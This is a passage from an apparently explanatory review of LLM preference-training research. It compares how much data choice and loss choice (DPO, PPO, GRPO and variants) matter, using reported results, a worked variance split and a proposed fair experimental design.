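Pan and colleagues' formula allows for both. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, one right and one wrong, and the student gives the right one 70% of the time. The right answer makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones, so both sources are worse than the student. SFT on the chosen answers would lower the student's accuracy towards 60%.

DPO gets a different training signal. The right answer beats the wrong one in 30% of the pairs (0.6 × 0.5), and the wrong one wins in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). The other half contain the same answer twice and provide no signal. The right answer wins 3 to 2, so with β = 1 its odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and the student's accuracy goes from 70% to 78%. With β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the ideal result is 99%. Real training stops well short of that, but it also raises the student's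 accuracy.

If the student itself writes the rejected answers, 70% of them are right. The wrong answer is then preferred more often than the right one, and with β = 1 the student falls to exactly 60%. Pan and colleagues describe this ceiling, which applies when the rejected answers are as good as the student's own. Weak pairs avoid it because their rejected answers are worse still.

The experimental results on the gap are more consistent than the papers' conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from seven sizes of Qwen model and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues used a different scale, so their pairs can't be placed exactly on this curve. If even their small gaps were past the point where the curve flattens, widening them would probably have little effect.

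They disagree more about the quality of the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that it mattered up to roughly the student's own level but little beyond that, while Pan and colleagues found large benefits right up to the best answers. Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of test. Pan and colleagues' 10.7-point gain was on AlpacaEval, and it would add only about one point to an average of 11 benchmarks. On GSM8K, their results levelled off too, and training on the best chosen answers scored only about a point higher than training on the fourth-best.

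Improving the chosen answers doesn't always raise the chat score. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, the student scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with chosen answers from the small Qwen model and 32.8% with Tülu 3's much stronger ones. A large gap between two strong models doesn't guarantee improvement either. When the pairs ranked answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model above those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions, DPO made the student worse. In these runs, both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than anything the student writes, because training then discourages good behaviour.

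### Small gains from choosing prompts

Since so many pairs seem to teach little, a developer might hope to find the valuable ones in advance. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by choosing prompts. For each prompt, the model writes five answers, and a reward model predicts how likely each answer is to beat each of the others. The prompt's score is the variance of these probabilities. The variance is zero when the reward model rates all five answers equally, since every probability is then 0.5, and it approaches its maximum of 0.25 when one answer is almost certain to win each comparison, since the probabilities are then all close to 0 or 1.

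Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO update for a prompt can't be larger than a constant times the cube root of this variance. The model can therefore learn very little from prompts with almost no variance. For other prompts the limit is loose, because cutting the variance to an eighth only halves the limit.

Separate models were trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

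| Model and prompts | Highest variance (%) | Random (%) | Lowest variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest-variance half performed best every time, so the effect is probably real. On UltraFeedback, it beat random selection by only 1.3 points for Llama and 0.2 for Mistral. The gains were larger, 2.6 and 3.4 points, with prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, possibly because UltraFeedback's prompts had already been selected, while Chatbot Arena's conversations came straight from users.

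In another experiment, Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original answers and labels. They describe the labels as human, although GPT-4 supplied the scores. Llama reached 34.3% when trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance and 32.5% when trained on all of them, so a small selected set can replace a much larger one. But the comparison didn't include a random 10% of prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the selection.

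Replacing the answers appears to have improved Llama more than selecting prompts did, even with half as many prompts. Llama reached 34.9% with a random half of the prompts, new answers from the model and labels from a reward model. It reached 32.5% with all the prompts and the original answers.

### The same pair can help one model and harm another

Most selection methods give each preference pair one score and assume the score holds for every model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption. It estimates each pair's influence by checking whether training on the pair would update the model in the same direction as an update that improves results on a separate validation set.

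When pairs were ranked by influence, models trained on the middle third improved most steadily, while those trained on the top third overfitted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a validation set of subjective preferences is an unreliable guide, so pairs that match it too closely are suspect.

Computing this influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a model of only 1 billion parameters. The paper therefore introduces a substitute that takes about five minutes. It measures how well the model already separates the two answers, and how the model's loss on the pair compares with the loss of a copy trained on the validation set. The method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. The table gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval against its own SFT version.

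| UltraFeedback pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% selected for the model | 87.1 | 71.5 |

Selecting by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but made no difference for Qwen. On Vicuna-Bench, a much smaller test, it lowered Qwen's win rate from 62.1% to 52.2%. Selecting for the particular model worked best here, beating selection by the reward model by about 3 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen. The reward model, a more general method, therefore gave most of the benefit over using all the pairs.

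The gains over the full dataset are much larger than those from choosing prompts by variance, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, while the AlpacaEval 2.0 scores above measure models against a strong outside model. Their method also benefited from a validation set made from a fifth of the original data. Still, the pairs it rejected look poor, since Llama's win rate was only 61.2% after training on them alone. Removing a random third of the data caused a far smaller drop.

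The selections for different models also overlapped only in part, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. The effect of a whole dataset can depend on the model too. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, the ORPO mix raised Llama's average by 2.0 points and lowered SmolLM3's by 0.9, with the same pairs and loss. A team that switches starting models may therefore have to choose its data again.

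## What happens when loss and data are varied in the same experiment?

Studies that vary only the loss and studies that vary only the data use different models and tests, so their gains are hard to compare. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues varied both on one model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT. They concluded that preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO. Their results put data first on most tests, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

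### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets and scored each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The average over the categories was 56.8 before preference training. Afterwards it ranged from 51.5, with votes that Chatbot Arena released in 2024, to 61.0, with UltraFeedback labelled by the average of GPT-4's aspect scores. The 14 datasets also include a version of UltraFeedback labelled by GPT-4's overall score, which gave 60.3.

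Larger datasets were not reliably better. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, scored 58.0, while SHP-2, with 500,000 pairs from web forums, scored 56.9. Size did seem to help within a dataset, since cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered its score from 57.8 to 56.7.

To compare algorithms, the team limited five of the datasets to 60,908 pairs each and trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on each dataset. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and used the same prompts for PPO.

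| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

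PPO had the higher average on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. The paper's final version, from NeurIPS 2024, has the same scores as the June preprint and adds a paired t-test, in which the difference is significant at the 5% level. But each score comes from a single training run. The paper also reports a score of 61.7 for what it describes as the same PPO setup that scored 62.2 here. That difference is 0.5 points, so the gaps of 0.1 on HH-RLHF and 0.3 on Nectar could easily be noise.

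The team then kept PPO and changed its reward model. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of six datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback raised the average to 62.8, mostly through better results on GSM8K.

Changing PPO's prompts helped when they matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% before PPO to 62%. Adding general maths and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's lowered the overall average slightly with all four reward models. On a Llama 3 model the same change was far more harmful, cutting the average from 65.8 to 58.9. Prompts come last in the paper's order of importance, but this drop is ten times PPO's average lead over DPO. (The paper's text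 says that DPO beat PPO on Llama 3, but its table gives DPO 64.1 and PPO at least 64.9 with UltraFeedback's prompts.)

### Why comparing 9.5 points with 0.7 is unfair

The best and worst of the 14 datasets are 9.5 points apart, about 14 times PPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO. That ratio isn't a fair measure of how much data matters relative to algorithms, because a range grows with the number of options. If the effects of datasets and algorithms came from the same normal distribution, the best and worst of 14 datasets would be about three times as far apart, on average, as two algorithms.

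Ivison and colleagues chose two established algorithms and tuned both, but their datasets included some that few developers would use alone for a general assistant. Safety accounts for 5.6 points of the 9.5-point range across datasets, because the model trained on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data scored only 58.1 on safety. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the range is 4.8 points. If the algorithms had included one as poor as the deep Q-networks in the ranking by Spangher and colleagues, the range across algorithms would probably have been wide too.

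A fairer comparison measures how much the score changes when a developer swaps one option for another. Switching between two of the five datasets, chosen at random, changes the average score by a mean of 2.8 points when the algorithm stays the same. Swapping the algorithm on the same dataset changes it by 0.7 points, so data matters about four times as much by this measure. On coding, however, swapping the algorithm changes the score by 2.9 points, more than the 2.2 points from swapping the dataset.

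### Splitting the variance

The ten averages in the table also allow a standard split of the variance into a part due to the data, a part due to the algorithm, and an interaction, which is whatever the two separate effects leave unexplained. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The mean of all ten scores is 58.06. The squared distances of the ten scores from it add up to 44.78.
2. The means for the five datasets, in the order of the table, are 57.00, 55.30, 57.85, 58.55 and 61.60. Their squared distances from 58.06 add up to 21.56. Each mean stands for two scores, so the data's part is 2 × 21.56 = 43.11.
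3. DPO's mean is 57.72 and PPO's is 58.40, each 0.34 from the overall mean. Each stands for five scores, so the algorithm's part is 10 × 0.34² = 1.16.
4. The remaining 0.51 is the interaction.

Dividing by 44.78 gives 96% for the data, 3% for the algorithm and 1% for the interaction. The same steps for the separate categories give quite different answers. (Rounding means that some rows don't add up to 100.)

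| Score | Data (%) | Algorithm (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety | 89 | 2 | 9 |
| Truthfulness | 88 | 5 | 8 |
| Reasoning | 52 | 12 | 35 |
| Coding | 43 | 37 | 20 |

The overall average hides much of the algorithm's effect because PPO's higher scores in some areas offset its lower scores in others. Compared with DPO, PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The 96% figure would mislead a developer who wants a coding assistant.

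Coding also shows an interaction between loss and data, since the choice of dataset affected scores much more with DPO than with PPO. Depending on the dataset, the coding score ranged from 39.0 to 45.9 with DPO and from 45.6 to 47.7 with PPO.

These shares depend on which options are in the table. Without Nectar, the algorithm has the largest share on coding, with 44% against 38% for data. Replacing PPO with a close relative of DPO would probably shrink the algorithm's share to almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested their data selection methods under both DPO and SLiC, but these losses are so similar that one can learn little about algorithms in general from such a design.

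The raw shares still depend on the number of options too, because a factor with five options picks up more from noise than one with two. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which splits the variance in safety benchmark scores between the model and the test settings, uses raw shares like these for its main result but removes the effect of noise with Hays' ω² when it examines each factor alone. If we count the interaction as noise, the corrected shares on coding are 21% for data and 31% for the algorithm. On the overall average they are 95% and 2%, almost the same as the raw shares.

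### How PPO limited the harm from poor data

The Chatbot Arena row has the largest gap between the algorithms in the table. Preference training on Chatbot Arena's votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, about half as large a drop. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from this dataset, since it averaged 0.2 points behind DPO on the other four.

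It is unclear what protected the model. PPO may have changed it less because the team trained for one pass over the data with PPO and three with DPO. They also chose the settings for both algorithms in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so neither was tuned for Chatbot Arena. A better dataset protected the model far more than the better algorithm did. With any of the other four datasets, the safety score stayed above 91 under both algorithms.

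### PPO writes its own training answers

All these calculations treat PPO as the algorithm and the preference pairs as the data. But as Ivison and colleagues point out, PPO also uses answers that the model writes during training. The share credited to the algorithm therefore includes the effects of both a different loss and different training examples.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) suggests that the results depend more on the examples than on the loss. It notes that PPO gained most on GSM8K, and proposes that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers. Its own experiments, which kept DPO and changed only the source of the answers, supported this.

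Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had already proposed breaking the algorithms down by whether they train on new answers from the model and whether their loss makes bad answers less likely as well as making good ones more likely.

| | Pushes bad answers down | Only pushes good answers up |
|---|---|---|
| New answers during training | PPO, REINFORCE | Repeated SFT on the model's best new answers |
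| Fixed answers | DPO, IPO | SFT on the chosen answers |

The experiments tested these properties on artificial tasks where the reward depended only on an answer's length. In one task, the shortest answers earned the highest reward, but the starting model seldom wrote short answers. Training on new answers and making bad answers less likely each helped. A version of DPO that did both learned faster and ended up better than methods that did only one. In another task, the best answers were close to the average length the model already produced, and all the methods performed about equally well. So how much the algorithm matters depends partly on how far the desired behaviour is from what the model already does.

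The new answers add no new human judgements, because the reward model that scores them was trained on the original preference pairs. Training on them applies the old judgements to answers the model actually gives. One could call this a better use of the same data or a new dataset, and comparing PPO with DPO can't show which description is right.

### How far better data can take DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of PPO's advantage they could reproduce by changing DPO's data. They used Llama 2 7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each pair has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness scores below come from a reward model and are relative to the model that SafeRLHF's creators released.

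| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| DPO with pairs of two unsafe answers removed | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| DPO with pairs of two safe answers removed | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds on the model's own answers | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |

Changing the data while keeping the DPO loss the same raised the share of safe answers from 55.4% to 99.9%. Someone who had compared PPO only with DPO trained on the original pairs would have attributed a 44-point safety gap to the algorithm, though better data could close it. But no version of DPO matched PPO on both safety and helpfulness. The version that was more helpful than PPO gave unsafe answers almost a fifth of the time.

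On programming problems, new answers weren't enough. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a collection of problems with automatic tests, so the labels were nearly perfect. On the introductory problems, the SFT model solved 38.6% within five attempts. DPO on the model's own answers lowered this to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. This is good evidence that the algorithm can matter even with accurate labels and mostly on-policy answers. (When the model found no correct solution, DPO used one from the dataset.)

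However, PPO needed three changes to reach this result. With a small batch and basic settings, it solved only 18.0% of the same problems. Normalising the scores within each batch raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. The best version of PPO beat the basic one by 26 points and DPO by 10. If Xu and colleagues had tested only the basic version, they would have found that DPO was much better.

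### Losses that act as filters

A loss can also change how much each example counts, even if the dataset stays the same. Some methods weight each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. With β = 1, an answer with a reward of 2 counts about 7.4 (e²) times as much as one with a reward of 0. A developer could get nearly the same effect by keeping the ordinary SFT loss and putting seven copies of the better answer in the dataset.

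Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used an even simpler case, a method they call 1–0 Reinforce. The model writes answers, and the loss gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. This is the same as deleting the wrong answers and running SFT on the rest, so a paper could correctly describe the method as either a reinforcement learning algorithm or a data filter.

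SFT has no equivalent to directly lowering the probability of bad answers, because repeating an example cannot give it a negative weight. So even if we count all reweighting as data work, part of the difference between losses remains.

### Crossed experiments since 2025

Few experiments have varied both the source of the answers and the loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the copy of the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. They trained separate models on maths problems and on ordinary user requests, and tested each on the kind of task it was trained for.

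| Loss | Copy updated | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO | never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO | every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Keeping the answers fresh added 5.0 points to DPO's maths score and 29.9 to its chat score. With fresh answers, DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points on maths and 7.9 on chat. Updating every ten steps worked nearly as well as updating at every step, so most of the benefit doesn't require fully online training.

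The choice of prompts and reward mattered even more for maths. Online DPO on user requests, with a reward model scoring the responses, lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training with the same loss on maths problems raised it to 58.7%.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not run GRPO on fixed answers, because GRPO's theory doesn't clearly cover that case. Without that result, nobody can calculate the interaction between loss and data, and stale answers might have hurt GRPO more than they hurt DPO, or less. The experiments also used only one starting model, and the standard errors for maths measure variation across repeated answers from a trained model, not across repeated training runs.

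Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations in the grid that Tajwar and colleagues had described. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on chemistry questions and measured how much its other skills declined. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce used new answers, while SimPO and SFT used fixed ones. Only GRPO and SimPO trained against wrong answers. For the same gain in chemistry, the model's other skills declined much less with new answers, and training against wrong answers made little difference.

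They also ran ordinary SFT on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The result matched reinforcement learning's balance between learning and forgetting, which suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers. In a toy task with images of digits, SFT did better than reinforcement learning when they gave it the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted. But such labels are hard to find for a language model, and the team needed a reinforcement learning run to produce the answers for SFT.

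The answer may differ for outcomes other than forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models trained with REINFORCE learned the new task less well than those trained with GRPO but forgot just as little. Both algorithms train on the model's own answers, so in this experiment the choice of algorithm mainly affected learning, while forgetting depended mainly on where the answers came from.

### Fresh answers don't suit every model

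The effect of on-policy data also depends on the model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) ran DPO on a Mistral 7B model that had only been through SFT, and pairs from a much stronger Qwen model worked better than Mistral's own. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which their developers had already post-trained more fully, outside data worked worse than the models' own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) tried every order of on-policy and outside data over two rounds of DPO and found a similar split. Llama 3 did better with its own answers from the start, Zephyr did so only after a round on outside data, and the small model Phi-2 never did.

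*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that neither the quality nor the coverage of the fixed data could by itself explain why on-policy answers work better. In *CroCo* (2026), which trains multilingual models on pairs they write themselves, pairs written by a model called aya-3B improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from aya-3B's pairs, and often nothing, although its own pairs had improved it in 10 of 14 settings, so no single quality score for aya-3B's pairs could predict both results.

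### A fair test

To settle whether the loss or the data matters more, researchers would have to train with every loss on every dataset. They should also train with each loss once on fixed answers and once on new ones, to separate the effect of the loss from that of the answers' source. They should compare only losses and datasets that a developer might seriously choose, because a single terrible dataset or algorithm can dominate the result. They should test several skills and report the result for each separately.

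Each combination of loss and dataset needs the same tuning budget, including its own search over β and the learning rate, on problems that aren't in the final tests. Each also needs several runs with different random seeds. With one run per combination, as in the study by Ivison and colleagues, the interaction between loss and data can't be told apart from noise. Five runs would cut the noise in each average by more than half, and the variation between them would show how large the noise is.

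Loss and data are harder to separate when models generate new answers during training, because each run produces its own dataset. Researchers could save the answers and scores from a PPO run and train DPO on them in the same order. If DPO matched PPO, PPO's advantage would come from its data. If it did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the DPO model would soon drift away from the model that wrote the answers. Training with PPO's loss on answers saved from an online DPO run as well would help show how much this drift matters.

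The experiment also has to include more than one model size, because Li found that the ranking of algorithms changed with scale. Three datasets, three losses, two sources of answers and two sizes make 36 combinations. If each combination gets one run at each of nine trial settings and five final runs at the best setting, the total is 504 training runs. For their 13-billion-parameter model, Ivison and colleagues needed about three days for a PPO run on UltraFeedback and nine hours for a DPO run. If half of the runs were online, the experiment would take more than two years on similar hardware. Smaller models would make it practical, but the result might not hold for the larger models that developers want to improve.

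## Does the same pattern appear in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

In 2025 researchers shifted their attention from DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is right, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The usual algorithm is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

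### How GRPO scores an answer

GRPO does without PPO's value model by comparing several answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage: (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. The words of an answer with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of an answer with a negative one become less likely. PPO's clip limits each change.
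5. The updated model writes new answers to the next problems.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek-R1 made this method famous in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a pretrained model without any SFT. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that this run took 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. R1's training alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning.

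Tülu 3 gave RLVR its name and used it as a last stage after SFT and DPO. Two months later, R1 made it the main source of improvement. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation with Lambert, Timbers recalls that DPO then disappeared from nearly all the leading recipes, though Olmo 3, which he and Lambert both worked on, kept it. They also note that results from R1's kind of training kept improving with more compute.

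### Variants that change one part of the formula

As with DPO, researchers soon published many variants. Four of the best known are:

| Variant | Main change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves out the division by the standard deviation |
| DAPO | Lets a word's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping, gives every word in a group equal weight, and replaces groups that are all right or all wrong |
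| GSPO | Measures how far the model has moved on the whole answer, not on each word |
| CISPO | Caps the weight of a word that has moved too far, where GRPO would ignore the word |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* starts from the standard deviation of a group in which k of G answers are right:

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

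Leaving aside clipping and answer length, GRPO's update for a problem is the average direction that makes the right answers more likely, minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely, multiplied by σ, the standard deviation of the answers' rewards. Dr. GRPO multiplies the same difference by σ² instead. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 when four are right and 0.33 when one is, so GRPO gives the first problem 1.5 times the weight of the second, and Dr. GRPO gives it 2.3 times the weight. The two methods update in the same direction on any single problem and differ only in how they weight problems, much as variants of DPO differ in how they weight pairs.

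DAPO discards the groups where σ is zero, which have no effect on the update, and fills the batch with problems that do affect it. This is a way of selecting data, although it came with a new algorithm. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) lists shaping the training data as one of two general principles for designing such methods.

### GRPO with two answers

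GRPO also has a lot in common with DPO. When a group has two answers, one right and one wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. The group is then a preference pair that the model wrote and a program labelled. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of two performed as well as groups of 16, while using an eighth of the answers and cutting training time by more than 70%.

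*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a more general link. With right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update is a weighted average of the same right-minus-wrong differences that DPO uses. But *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) argues that the weights make the two methods different. In its example, two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. Their GRPO advantages differ by 2.0 if they are the whole group, but by only 0.89 if the group also contains answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. In DPO, other answers can't change the weight of a pair.

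Suppose the model solves each problem 10% of the time, and a group of answers is useful only if it includes both right and wrong ones. Sixteen answers to one problem form a useful group 81% of the time. Two answers to each of eight problems produce 1.4 useful pairs on average, but each problem yields a useful pair only 18% of the time. This suggests that smaller groups get more from the same amount of computing but less from each problem. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found this trade-off in models with 7 billion parameters. The models learned most from a given number of problems with groups of 32, but smaller groups worked better when computing was limited.

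### Which choices raise the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the largest study of these choices. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems and held out 1,000 of them to measure progress. They then fitted a curve to the share of answers that were right, R, after an amount of computing C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

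R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. A change to the recipe can therefore raise the ceiling, help the model approach it with less compute, or both.

The first round of experiments changed one component at a time in a recipe close to GRPO, with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling substantially. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all gave similar results, so the main difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO hardly mattered. One of the biggest gains came from computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

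The researchers then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. This time most versions reached about the same ceiling. Three identical runs had shown that differences of up to 0.02 could be chance. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. If both versions reached half their total gain with the same amount of compute, the version with DAPO's loss would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its gain.

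The precision fix may explain part of the contrast between the two rounds. The software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same word, and the loss uses the ratio between them. Khatri and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic helps GRPO and DAPO a lot but makes little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL. CISPO's early lead may therefore have come partly from being less affected by this numerical error. Anyone comparing the losses without the fix would have credited the whole gain to the formula. CISPO still has a practical advantage because it is much less sensitive than DAPO to the choice of clipping limit.

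Other changes raised the ceiling more dependably. A larger Llama 4 model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Larger batches and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, but both looked worse early in training, so short experiments can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. CISPO, the loss that Khatri and colleagues chose, failed in Li's small study, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 0.15% on GSM8K.

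### Tricks that depend on the model and the problems

By mid-2025, published advice about several parts of GRPO was contradictory. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the main points of disagreement on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both the pretrained models and the versions that Qwen's developers had already post-trained. Each training set contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard maths problems.

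Most of the advice turned out to be right in some settings and wrong in others:

- Leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all answers are soon right and σ becomes tiny. On hard problems it made little difference.
- Giving every word equal weight, as DAPO does, helped the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model. For the post-trained one, giving every answer equal weight usually worked better.
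- A higher clipping limit helped post-trained models but did little for pretrained ones, and sometimes harmed them. The best limit was 32% at 4 billion parameters and 28% at 8 billion.
- Ignoring answers that ran over the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but not much when it was 20,000.

A paper that tests one trick on one model and one set of problems can therefore report a real gain that disappears with other models or problems. Liu and colleagues also built a simple method, Lite PPO, from PPO's ordinary loss and two of the tricks. Its average score across six maths tests was higher than those of GRPO and DAPO. The shaded bands in their plots show how much accuracy fluctuated during training, not how much it varied between seeds, so small differences between the curves may not be reliable.

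### How much improvement survives retesting?

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under the same conditions. Many papers had relied on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Scores for the same model could differ by more than ten points between random seeds, so the study tested each model ten times.

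Several of the models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, gains that are within the noise. DeepScaleR scored 37.0% and was the only one with clear gains across the tests. On AIME 2025, it scored 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for R1-Distill-1.5B.

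Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had only been pretrained. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 problem set from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the project. Qwen's own post-trained version still scored higher, at 82.9%.

Later work showed that the poor results on R1-Distill-1.5B were not due to a limit of reinforcement learning. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with plain GRPO and one addition, DAPO's higher clipping limit. They kept every setting fixed for 4,380 steps, which took 32 Nvidia A800 processors about 15 days. They then used the same settings on a second model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. The table gives average scores on nine maths tests.

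| Training | From R1-Distill-1.5B (%) | From OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 56.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 44.9 | – |
| ProRL-V2 | 53.1 | – |
| QuestA | – | 63.8 |
| JustRL | 54.9 | 64.3 |

ProRL-V2 used nine training stages with changing settings, and QuestA added partial solutions to its training problems as hints. JustRL matched both with about half the compute, by He and colleagues' estimate. Its lead over DeepScaleR probably comes largely from longer training, since its model generated about five times as many answers.

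The comparison isn't controlled, because the projects used different problems. JustRL trained only on maths, whereas ProRL-V2's predecessor, ProRL, used a mix of reasoning tasks, so a comparison on maths alone probably favours JustRL. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the settings, the problems or the checker made their recipe work. The results do show that these scores can be reached without the extra stages.

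### Problems, checkers and environments

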